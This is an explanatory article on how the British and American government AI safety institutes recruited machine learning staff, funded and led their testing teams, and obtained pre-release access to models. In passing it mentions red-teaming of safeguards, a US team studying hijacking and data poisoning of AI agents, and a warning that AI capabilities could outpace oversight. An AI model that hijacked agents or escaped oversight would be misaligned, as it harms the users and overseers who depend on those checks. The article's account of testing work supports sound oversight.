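# How government AI safety institutes built in-house technical teams, and what the teams made possible

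## What the institutes are and why governments wanted their own researchers

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies the most capable artificial intelligence models and the risks they pose. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and a year later ten such bodies belonged to an international network. Few can compel companies to act. The British institute and, on a smaller scale, the American one hired machine learning researchers and engineers to test models directly, including models not yet available to the public.

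### Frontier models and evaluations

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft a letter, so even its developer cannot list in advance everything it will be able to do. Governments adopted roughly the same definition in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) quotes at length. They included general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, along with some narrower systems with dangerous abilities. They attributed the risks partly to the fact that nobody fully understands what these models can do. Because the frontier moves as the technology improves, a government that stopped testing in 2023 would know very little about today's frontier models.

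An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the measures a developer adds to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. *Our First Year*, by the UK institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, describes three methods. Automated benchmarks ask a model hundreds of questions to gauge its abilities quickly. In red-teaming, people deliberately attack a system to find weaknesses to fix; the institute gives this work to specialists in a particular threat, who take the model through a detailed scenario. Human uplift studies resemble randomised controlled trials. People such as novices or computer science undergraduates attempt a potentially harmful task with the help of AI, and researchers measure how much the help improves their chances of success. A benchmark is far cheaper than an uplift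 study, but a high score shows only that the model has the knowledge, not whether a person could use it.

Ilott and Leung stress that these tests are not government safety certificates. The institute never endorses a model as safe, and it withholds some results because they contain sensitive material. This is understandable when a test measures, for example, whether a model can help someone make chemical weapons. But outsiders therefore cannot check much of the work, and a good deal of the evidence for the institute's value comes from the institute itself.

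### Why not rely on the companies?

Developers test their own models and publish some of what they find. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, thought it would go badly if governments relied on those reports. Governments then learned about AI mostly by convening experts, which the two considered too slow and haphazard. They predicted that companies' knowledge would pull further ahead of governments', that new products would surprise policymakers, and that hurried, badly informed laws would follow. They also expected privately funded measurement schemes, built around commercial interests, to fill the gap. Clark worked at Anthropic, whose models the UK institute later tested, so the concern also came from inside the industry.

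Unverified safety claims remain a concern. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting the outputs of AI on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in the country's arrangements. As an example, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, told the Prime Minister on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI (Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). When a company decides what its evaluator may publish, a minister who reads the evaluation sees only what the company allowed. Officials who run the tests themselves avoid this problem, but they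 still need the company to give them the model.

### The 2021 proposal and absorptive capacity

Well before any AI safety institute existed, Stix (2021) argued in *Foundations for the Future* that AI governance bodies need technical capacity of their own, meaning both equipment and people. With in-house computing power, data and test facilities, officials can run their own measurements and check what others tell them is possible. Without these, they give power to the actors who have them, who become the only source on what the technology can do and can steer the rules towards their own interests. Stix thought expert networks and panels could work alongside staff, and did not want governments to stop consulting outsiders or to become technology companies. But whether staff know what to ask outside experts depends, Stix argued, on the expertise already inside the institution and on whether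 people there get the chance to keep it current.

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to do a central part of the measuring themselves. They thought the results would fit policy better if the people measuring worked close to the people making decisions. Public servants would also build skills that other departments could use, and form better technical relationships with industry and academia. Governments would own tools they could reuse for new questions, and would depend less on third parties. Whittlestone and Clark still accepted that governments could subcontract a good part of the work.

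The 2021 plan ruled out, in a footnote, privileged access to companies' internal information. Governments would study only what an ordinary customer could get. The institutes instead went on to ask for pre-deployment access, meaning permission and the technical means to test a model before its public release. This gives earlier warning, but it makes the tester dependent on the company's consent, which the 2021 plan had avoided.

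Stix's question about staff and their advisers also came up in earlier research on companies. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined the term as an organisation's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it, and argued that this ability depends largely on what the organisation already knows. A company that does its own research also learns to follow other people's. Consultants and new recruits are an imperfect substitute, because much of what makes expertise useful is familiarity with how the company works, which people learn only from inside. A single well-informed go-between is not enough either if colleagues cannot understand the information. In the extreme case, which Cohen and Levinthal called "lockout", a company that stops investing in a fast-moving field can no longer recognise the signals that would show it what it is missing,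 so it sees no reason to start again. On this account, an organisation without practitioners may be unable to judge good advice or act on it, and may not notice that it can't.

Cohen and Levinthal were writing about firms and tested their theory on firms' research spending, so applying it to a ministry is an analogy. The theory favours employing practitioners over convening a panel every few months. But recruiting a team quickly from AI companies resembles the kind of purchase that they thought had limited effect. Such recruits know the models but have yet to learn how a government department reaches a decision, and the officials who receive their findings may still lack the background to use them.

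### Names and dates

The UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with an initial £100 million, and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. At the start of November, the government hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *AI Safety Institute*, the institute's chair, Hogarth (2024), reports that 28 countries, including China and the United States, backed the summit's declaration. Nine leading AI companies also agreed at the summit to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. The Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, then made the taskforce a longer-term body, the AI Safety Institute.

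The United States announced its own institute the same month, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. NIST (2024) traces the institute to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and describes its task as developing tests, evaluations and guidelines. Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues group these three as a "first wave" of technical government bodies with a safety mandate and no regulatory powers, and distinguish them from the European Union's AI Office, which tests models but also regulates the market. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members, first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

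Both founding institutes changed their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute on 14 February. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June that the American one would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. It stayed within NIST and became the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial systems (NIST, 2025). Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names but kept testing as part of their work. The American body has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press story in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The UK institute and the US institute are the same two bodies under all of these names.

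### Three kinds of body

Governments that want expert help with AI have set up different kinds of bodies, sometimes under the same name. An in-house technical team consists of researchers and engineers whom the government employs to build and run tests. The clearest example is the UK's AI Security Institute, which says it has more than 100 technical staff. A coordinating institute mainly organises or funds work that other organisations do. India's AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in 2025 as a hub for universities and other research partners, is an example. An advisory body gives opinions but does not test models. An example was the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which Stix cites as an external panel.

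Real institutions mix these functions. The UK institute also gives out more than £15 million in grants, and its advisory board includes Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning. By February 2024 it was building its tests with over 20 partner organisations. The labels describe only what a body mainly does. Some of the UK institute's success may have come from its grants, partners or advisers, and might have happened without the large technical staff.

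### The chain of claims and its rivals

The argument for an in-house team is that a government can test models if it hires people who can build and run evaluations. Developers take good tests seriously and so give the team access to models before release. The testers can then influence developers, for instance by finding a weakness in the safeguards while there is still time to fix it. What the staff learn from this work also improves the advice ministers receive.

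An example of the last link in the chain came in November 2026. The institute wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities could come to advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them, and he read from the letter to MPs. A panel of professors could have sent a similar letter, so this is evidence for the chain only if the institute's own testing gave its letter content or weight that a panel's would have lacked.

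Something other than the technical staff might explain each step, and for access the obvious alternative is political pressure. The nine companies made their promise at a summit chaired by the British Prime Minister, to a government whose taskforce was barely five months old. Hogarth links the promise to demonstrations that the taskforce gave at the summit. He may be right, but the dates fit just as well with companies wanting to please a head of government. Politics can also take access away. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. A few weeks later, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), citing *The Telegraph*, reported that the White House was reversing a decision to block British officials from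 testing advanced American models. If those reports are right, having researchers ready to test models was not enough to keep access.

The effect of funding is harder to separate from the effect of in-house staff, because funding pays for the staff. The UK institute has £66 million a year and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion, whereas Araujo and colleagues put the US institute's funding for 2024/2025 at $10 million. If the UK team achieved more, its larger budget may be the reason, and the institute might have achieved as much by spending the same money on contractors.

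Security clearances matter because governments have information about weapons and cyber attacks that they will not share with university laboratories. Whittlestone and Clark expected some security monitoring to depend on classified data that only governments hold. If developers value this knowledge most, a few cleared specialists could be more useful to them than a large group of machine learning engineers.

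Access also depends on the companies' self-interest. The UK institute has no legal power to compel a company to share a model, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes it as relying on the labs' goodwill. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Brad Smith of Microsoft all welcomed the institute at its founding, before it had tested an unreleased model. A company might cooperate because it gets free expert testing or because cooperation looks better than a new law, but it can withdraw access when cooperating no longer suits it.

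Companies' self-interest is only partly a rival explanation to the skill of the staff, though, because free testing is worth having only if the testers are good. Stix also suggested in 2021 that companies would gain from better-informed officials, whose rules would be less knee-jerk. These explanations can be distinguished in cases where only one factor changed, such as when a team lost access but kept its people, or kept testing after a new government with different priorities took office.

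## How the UK brought machine learning researchers into the civil service

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and entrepreneur, became chair of the Foundation Model Taskforce in June 2023. The taskforce sat inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience in the field and had paused a PhD in April to join the department. Hogarth published these figures in September in the taskforce's first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). In eleven weeks, the taskforce had recruited people who had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and smaller AI safety research groups, raising its researchers' combined experience to more than 50 years.

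Three more progress reports followed, ending with the AI Safety Institute (AISI)'s *Fourth progress report* (2024). The last row of the table below comes from DSIT's annual report (2026).

| Date | Technical researchers or staff | Collective years of frontier AI experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 |
| September 2023 | not given | over 50 |
| October 2023 | not given | 150 |
| February 2024 | 23 | 168 |
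| May 2024 | over 30 | not given |
| March 2026 | over 100 | not given |

### What the years measure

Hogarth promised to judge the taskforce by its collective years of frontier AI experience, meaning the total number of years that members of its research team had worked in the field. In February 2024 he still called this its core performance indicator. One advantage of this recruitment target is that the taskforce could not meet it by hiring many new graduates.

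A team's combined years of experience are a poor measure of what it can do. Fifty years could mean five people with ten years each or 25 people with two. The total does not show who works full-time, and Yarin Gal, the taskforce's first research director, kept a post at Oxford. It rises even when nobody joins, because 23 people who stay for a year add 23 years. It also shows little about whether the experience fits the job, since someone can publish on learning algorithms for a decade without ever building a test of whether a model helps with a cyber attack.

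The reports also do not define what counts as frontier experience. If both figures cover the same people, the 168 years average about seven for each of the 23 researchers in February 2024. OpenAI had released GPT-3, an early example of the kind of model the institute tests, less than four years before, so the total must include a good deal of older machine learning research.

The total rose by about 100 years in the seven weeks before the Bletchley summit, but by only 18 between November and January. Hogarth described the months after the summit as a time to consolidate the team, and two of its early recruits left in that period. By May 2024 he was reporting the number of researchers instead of their total years.

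### Headcount and budget in 2026

In February 2024 the institute aimed to have 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of that year. It now has over 100 technical staff and about 200 staff in total, according to its June 2026 advert for a new director. Roughly half its staff do non-technical work, such as policy, operations or work with the security services. A government planning to hire 100 researchers should probably expect to employ nearly as many other staff.

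DSIT set aside £240 million for the institute over the four financial years from 2026–27. That averages £60 million a year, a little below the £66 million on AISI's *About* page, so unless other money arrives, the institute's budget will stay flat or shrink slightly. Staff cannot account for all of it, because even if all 200 people earned £162,500, the top of the advertised range for the director, salaries and employer pension contributions would come to about £42 million a year. The rest has to cover computing, outside research and other expenses. The Alignment Project, a grant programme the institute launched, has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams.

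### Recruiting against the AI companies

In the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report (2023), Hogarth wrote that the hardest part of building the team was persuading leading researchers to work for the government. Pay for machine learning researchers had risen sharply, and the big laboratories also offered prestige and a chance to learn from the best people in the field. Hogarth conceded that the taskforce could not compete on pay and proposed to attract recruits with its mission instead. They would join the first team in any G7 government able to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

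AI companies have missions too, so it helped that the taskforce had more specific things to offer. One was colleagues, and each senior appointment made the next one easier. In July 2023 a possible recruit told Hogarth and Rajkumar that the taskforce might get some good people, but perhaps never anyone like Geoffrey Irving, who led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Irving is best known for "debate", a proposed method of supervising AI systems by having them argue against each other. Seven months later he joined as a research director, together with Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience. Hogarth announced both appointments in a report that also listed vacancies and invited anyone who would love to work with such people to apply.

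Hogarth also wanted government researchers to have the same resources as those at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. Several companies had promised access to their models that June, and the data science team at 10 Downing Street helped with computing. For larger experiments, the taskforce supported plans for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol with thousands of specialised chips. Isambard-AI did not launch until July 2025, so anyone who joined in 2023 partly to use it had to wait nearly two years.

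In May 2024 the institute announced an office in San Francisco, partly to work closely with the United States and partly to recruit there as well as in the UK. Researchers in California could then join without moving to London.

Hogarth also presented the taskforce as a start-up inside government. He promised to hire at start-up speed and modelled its progress reports on start-ups' updates to investors. Legally, though, it was an ordinary part of DSIT, subject to Treasury spending controls, and the department's most senior official answered for its accounts. Hogarth, who reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State, joked that he was still learning to speak "civil service". The taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, already knew the civil service well. He had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office and, before that, the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team. Hogarth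 wrote that building the team of civil servants had been as important as building the technical one.

The taskforce started work with outside partners before its own staff were in place. By the end of October 2023 it had 11 partner organisations, including ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, and Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm. Another partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, lent the taskforce two of its founders. The team developed the research it showed at Bletchley with these partners, so the demonstrations that Hogarth credits with winning the companies' promise are weaker evidence for the value of in-house staff than they might seem.

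It is hard to tell which of these offers worked. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gives as one reason that coordination on AI is important and short of resources, and mentions being asked about the move by people considering it themselves. That supports Hogarth's bet that the mission would attract researchers. But Irving is someone who accepted, and the progress reports do not show how many good candidates declined or whether pay was the reason.

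Political attention may have helped recruit the first few dozen people, but it can't account for most of the hiring. The first recruits joined a few weeks before a world summit, when the body had Prime Minister Sunak's personal backing. The technical staff more than tripled between May 2024 and spring 2026, even though the summit was over and Sunak lost office in July 2024.

### The legal route

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to appoint civil servants on merit, through fair and open competition. This process is slow for senior posts. Candidates for the director's job in 2026 had to send a two-page CV and a statement of up to 750 words. Those shortlisted then had a "fireside chat", a take-home task, an exercise with staff and a panel interview, and the winner needed security clearance before starting. AI researchers expect to be hired faster. According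 to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), they normally start work one week after applying. That seems fast even for a start-up, but a candidate with several offers is unlikely to wait months for the one that pays least.

Section 12 of the Act allows the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, to exempt an appointment from open competition. The Commission must be satisfied either that the needs of the civil service justify the exemption or that the appointment is part of a government employment initiative. Its *Exceptions* page lists ten categories of exception, including temporary appointments, secondments and highly specialist skills.

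A department can usually make a temporary appointment on its own authority, and the Commission audits such decisions. The department needs the Commission's approval beforehand if the job is at Pay Band 2 of the senior civil service or above. Pay Band 2 is director level, two steps below the head of a department. Approval is also required if the salary is at least the minimum for that band, whatever the grade, so a department needs it to hire a software engineer at that salary, even one who manages no staff.

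DSIT was already using exceptions regularly at lower grades. Its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request reported 13 in July 2024 and three more by 30 August. Only one of the 16 was in the senior civil service. The department said many of its recent exceptions were for technical staff on short-term appointments at the institute, who had skills the civil service lacked. It did not give a number for the institute alone.

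In 2024 the institute raised its difficulty with the Commission. DSIT argued in its business case that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills. The Commission responded by piloting "class approvals", in which it sets conditions before the candidates are known. The conditions cover the type of role and how the institute must assess people for it, including technical and behavioural interviews. The institute can then find people, interview them and make offers without going back to the Commission each time. It reports the details of each person it appoints, and the Commission checks that the institute has kept to the conditions.

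A "bulk approval" also covers several appointments at once, but only for people the department has already named. It would be little use to a recruiter who has just found a good engineer and needs to make an offer within a week.

The first class approvals covered a small number of people. As the institute's reports came in, the Commission expanded the pilot and raised the number of exceptions DSIT could make. It has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

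Class approvals can explain only part of the institute's growth. By early February 2024 it already had 23 technical researchers, and nearly all of them must have joined before the approvals existed. Most of the growth from about 30 to over 100 came afterwards, so faster hiring may have helped. But by then the institute also had a secure budget and a much better reputation.

### Who came in under class approvals

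The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* lists senior appointments that departments made in this way. The list for April to September 2025 has 33 entries from across government, 15 of them for the institute. Six of the institute's entries are dated 24 October, after the period ended, but the dates record when the Commission received notice, so the appointments may have been made earlier.

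Seven of the 15 are engineers or managers of engineers, three in research engineering and four in software. Four more are researchers or data scientists, including a head of alignment, who leads work on making AI systems behave as intended. The other four are a head of testing, a technical engagement lead, a technical programme manager and a chief information security officer. The larger number of engineers makes sense for an organisation that has to build and run its own tests. The security role matters because companies are unlikely to give an unreleased model to a body that might leak it.

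All 15 are temporary, last 24 months and are at Pay Band 2. The Commission counts someone as Pay Band 2 if either their grade or their salary reaches that level. A "research engineer" is unlikely to hold a director's grade, so these engineers are probably on the list because of their salaries. The 2026 advert for the institute's director gave a salary range starting at £100,000, which gives a rough idea of the amount. The government could not match the companies, as Hogarth said, but it stretched its pay scales a long way, and the class approvals made it practical to do so repeatedly.

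The 18 entries from elsewhere in government are all secondments. Twelve of the secondees are lawyers on loan to the Competition and Markets Authority for five to eight months, and others are academics advising the Foreign Office. Secondees usually have an employer to go back to. The institute is the only body in the list that used its approval to hire people as temporary government employees.

The institute made at least fifteen senior hires by this route. The Commission leaves out people whose names are confidential, which probably affects the count for a body that works on weapons and cyber attacks. The list also excludes everyone below Pay Band 2, so it can't show what share of the institute's 100 or more technical staff arrived without open competition.

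### Short contracts, lower pay and old employers

Cohen and Levinthal valued inside knowledge of an organisation, and a 24-month contract leaves recruits little time to gain it and then use it. The people whose appointments DSIT reported in April 2025 will finish their terms around spring 2027. The institute can extend their contracts, but at this level every extension needs the Commission's approval. Short terms also bring in a steady supply of people fresh from the laboratories, which keeps a team's knowledge current in a field that changes every few months.

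Some people left much sooner. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who helped set up the research programme, returned to academia after six months. Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in the social harms of AI whose recruitment Hogarth announced at the end of October 2023, had left her post as a research director by early February 2024, partly to concentrate on other projects. But Irving and Summerfield were still among the institute's leaders in 2026, and Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI in October 2023, stayed full-time for almost three years. The four progress reports contain no turnover rate, and these cases are too few to show whether the institute loses people faster than a company would.

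The institute has grown despite the pay gap. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with attracting top technical talent on lower salaries than the private sector pays, although the evidence they link to is the Commission's own article. They call the technical staff its most critical asset and worry about overstretching them. They think the institute should avoid work that others could do, such as funding research or leading the use of AI in public services. Lower pay makes this warning more pressing, because people who took a pay cut to do important research have little reason to stay if they end up doing something else.

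The institute recruits from the companies it tests, which could compromise its neutrality. Hogarth argued in 2023 that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, because otherwise companies would be marking their own homework. Yet Leung had led OpenAI's work on governance, and Irving had led teams at both OpenAI and DeepMind. The institute probably could not have found such people elsewhere, since few others have worked on frontier models from the inside. According to the first report of the Frontier AI Taskforce, all appointees are subject to DSIT's normal conflict-of-interest policy and to the business appointment rules, which can restrict the jobs that officials take after they leave.

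Those rules suit clear cases, such as a shareholding in, or a job offer from, a company whose model the official is testing. They do less about a general wish to stay on good terms with a likely future employer, and short contracts strengthen that wish. A researcher with 24 months in government has to think about the next job almost from the start, and the companies under test are the obvious places to look. Testers also have an incentive to be tough on those companies, because finding a serious flaw can make their name. Permanent posts would weaken the incentive to please a future employer, but would lose some of the fresh knowledge that turnover brings.

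Appointing people by exception also meant giving up open competition, which guards against patronage and gives a chance to people the recruiters have never met. Hogarth described how AI researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area had been urging people in their networks to join the taskforce. Recruiting through networks is an efficient way to find good candidates, but it tends to find people who resemble those already there. However, the 2023 reports link to application forms and public job postings, so people appointed by exception were not necessarily recruited through personal contacts.

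Kate Owen, the Commission's chief executive, responds that it helped the institute "not by lowering standards" but by applying its principles with judgement and flexibility. The technical interviews support this, since they test an engineer's ability more directly than a 750-word statement does. But Owen is defending an arrangement the Commission designed, and her account includes a grateful quotation from Leung. The published list is a better safeguard because anyone can check the job titles, pay band and contract length. However, it omits how many people the institute considered for each post and where the successful candidates worked before, which outsiders would need to know to judge the worries about closed networks and old employers.

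After public interest in several civil service appointments, the Civil Service Commission had also reviewed the exceptions that departments made on their own authority in July and August 2024. It reported that there were fewer than usual for such a period and was largely satisfied with how departments had handled them. It still asked every department to justify each exception clearly and to put requests through several stages of authorisation. When it followed up in December 2025, only about half of the organisations had fully adopted its recommendations.

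### New leaders in 2026

The institute's leadership began to change in autumn 2025. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Ilott had been promoted within DSIT and that Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, had taken over as interim director. Leung, by then the institute's chief technology officer, had become the Prime Minister's AI adviser that August and was splitting her time between the two jobs.

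In July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, reorganised the centre of government. DSIT ceased to exist, according to The Stack's *Patrick Vallance put in charge of new UK AI taskforce*. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* announced that responsibility for the institute would pass to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. That office also houses a new AI Taskforce, which directs the government's AI strategy and shares only its name and some of its people with the taskforce of 2023. One of those people is Ilott, whom the government chose to lead the new taskforce under Lord Vallance as chair, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

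The institute got a permanent director in August. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that the job went to Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur who had helped set up the institute, and that Nate Burnikell, a civil servant, became chief strategy officer. Beaumont went back to GCHQ. De Zoete had been a political adviser to Conservative ministers and had run the digital side of the campaign to leave the European Union, according to Trendall's *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (2026). A Labour government put him in charge, which suggests that support for the institute no longer depends on which party holds office.

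Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes this to personal circumstances and says she would stay on as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to the new taskforce. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, Brigit Goebelbecker left in October to run the charity, after two years working on strategy with the institute's executives.

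In about a year, the institute replaced its founding director, lost its chief technology officer as a full-time leader and moved to a different part of government. The advert for de Zoete's job had described two equal leaders: a director for policy, security and operations, and a chief research officer for the science. The director would work with the chief research officer to give ministers technically sound advice. At the end of November, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote to Burnham as the institute's directors, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. De Zoete came from politics and business, and Burnikell from the civil service.

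## How the US built a smaller team and kept it through a change of government

The United States put its institute inside NIST, which develops methods of measurement and writes voluntary standards. The choice made sense because testing a model is a kind of measurement and NIST already had a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. But it left the institute unable to order a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, compares the institute with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, shares the results with the public and sets national standards. The AI institute tests models when companies agree to it, writes voluntary guidelines and, since mid-2026, no longer publishes its results.

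The institute's lack of enforcement power may have helped it in some ways, since a company is probably more willing to show an unreleased model to an agency that cannot fine it. But being part of NIST also bound the institute to federal pay scales and hiring rules, and made it dependent on Congress for funding each year.

### Ten million dollars a year

The institute's annual allocation was $10 million in November 2026, unchanged from 2024/2025 and about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News.

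The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates funding of about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to federal agencies' technology, lent another $10 million over fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Because the loan covers only two years, it is an unreliable basis for hiring permanent staff.

IFP also estimated the staff, computing and programme costs of the tasks the Trump administration had given the institute. A minimal version of the institute would cost $26 million a year. It could run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, but would have to skip many secondary tasks and could do little with companies or foreign partners. A properly equipped version would cost $84 million a year. By this estimate, the institute had a little over half the money needed for the minimal version.

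Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to make the institute permanent in law, said it probably needed close to $100 million a year, a higher figure than IFP's, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The same article reports that Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told lawmakers the institute would benefit from more resources. OpenAI also asked policymakers to give it more money. Despite this support from Congress, the White House and the industry it tests, the institute had not received a larger appropriation by late 2026.

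NIST does not publish the institute's headcount, but the budget gives a rough ceiling. If an employee costs $200,000 a year in pay and benefits, a budget of $10 million would employ 50 people and leave nothing for computing. Unless other agencies lend staff or pay for some of the work, the real number is probably well below 50, compared with about 200 at the UK institute.

### The first leaders and the terms of hiring

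In February 2024, the Commerce Department named Elizabeth Kelly director and Elham Tabassi chief technology officer of the US AI Safety Institute. It announced five more leaders in April (*U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Only one of them, Paul Christiano, was responsible for testing models.

Christiano, the head of AI safety, had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, where he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. He had also founded the Alignment Research Center, whose testing group, ARC Evals, later became the independent organisation METR. The UK taskforce had worked with ARC Evals in 2023, so both governments drew on the very small number of people who had already tested frontier models.

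The other four handled operations, strategy, civil society and international work. Adam Russell, the chief vision officer, had managed research programmes for the military and the intelligence agencies. Rob Reich, a political scientist, took leave from Stanford to advise the institute and lead its contact with civil society. Hogarth had counted researchers in his progress reports in London, whereas most of the people named in the American announcement would manage or represent the institute.

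NIST could fill technical posts using direct-hire authority, which lets a US agency appoint qualified applicants without the usual rating and ranking. Citing a severe shortage of candidates, it used this authority to recruit research engineers and scientists to work on the security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The UK's class approvals served the same purpose but went further, letting the UK institute approach an engineer directly and make an offer, while NIST still had to advertise.

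NIST's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* advertised a salary of $121,785 to $197,200 (very roughly £90,000 to £150,000) for a post in San Francisco. That is not obviously less than the UK institute pays its senior engineers, although San Francisco is expensive and the AI companies there pay far more. The small number of posts was probably a bigger handicap than the pay. This notice was for one vacancy, whereas the UK institute reported 15 senior appointments in one six-month list.

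### A new president and a new mission

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and Kelly left the following month. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described a "hollowing out" of both NIST and the institute. According to the analysis, the institute's reduced capacity was less surprising than NIST's, because Biden had created it to pursue his own approach to AI. Vice President JD Vance had just made clear at a summit in Paris that the new administration would not continue that approach.

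The institute was vulnerable to cuts. That February the administration began dismissing probationary employees across the federal government. These employees are in their first year or two in a post and have few rights against dismissal. The institute was founded in November 2023, so it must have had many of them. Without a published headcount, it is unclear how many it lost. Many of the UK institute's recruits had 24-month contracts, so they were hardly more secure on paper, but no British government tried to dismiss them.

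The Lawfare analysis also warned that the administration might find it harder to pursue the opportunities of AI without leading researchers to help it decide when and how to invest. The administration did in the end find a use for the institute. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, he gave it the aim of ensuring American dominance of AI standards, as Robertson, in *US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute*, reported. The AI Action Plan, Trump's strategy of July 2025, then gave the institute 17 tasks. According to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a call for experts from December 2025, they covered:

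- research on the security of AI systems
- evaluations for national security
- analysis of global competition in AI
- the science of measurement
- coordination between agencies
- voluntary standards

The call for experts also mentioned measuring foreign political bias in models, which would have looked out of place in the institute of 2024. But the testing changed less than the new name suggests. Christiano's job under Biden had already been to test models for "capabilities of national security concern". A government worried about safety and one worried about China both care whether a model can help someone break into a computer network, and the same engineers can run the test for either.

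The institute's technical work continued after the change of government, judging by publications listed by NIST. Under Biden it tested unreleased models jointly with the UK institute and drafted guidance for developers on managing risks. Under Trump it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote about the statistics of evaluations and reviewed ways of monitoring AI systems after release. It also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, evaluate AI before agencies purchase it. Work with civil society seems to have fared worst. The institute had a senior adviser for this work in 2024, but no team's published duties included it in 2026.

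This is good evidence that the teams' functions continued, but weaker evidence that their staff stayed. NIST describes the teams without naming their members, and ABC News mentions departures without saying how many people left, so these sources don't rule out the loss of most of the original staff.

### Six teams, none of them hiring

The institute had six teams in September 2026, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*.

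| Team | Main work |
|---|---|
| Agent Security | Attacks on AI agents, such as hijacking and data poisoning, and guidance on preventing them |
| Applied Systems | Studies of how AI performs in real work, and checks on whether benchmarks measure what they should |
| Chem/Bio | Tests of chemical and biological abilities, including the design of biological molecules |
| Cyber | Tests of whether models can find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them |
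| Frontier Assessment | General capabilities of American and foreign models, tests before release and briefings for officials |
| Partnerships | Agreements with developers and universities, and voluntary standards |

Much of this repeats the December 2025 call for experts almost word for word, except that "SI" has replaced "AI". Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reported that Trump had ordered the executive branch to use the term "Super Intelligence". That order seems to explain the institute's latest name, and there is little sign that the technical work changed.

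Staff work in person, in Washington or San Francisco, and must be US citizens. Most federal civil service jobs also require citizenship, but the rule limits hiring more for an AI team than for most others, because so many machine learning researchers in California come from other countries. The advantage is that citizens can more easily get the clearances needed for work with the intelligence agencies.

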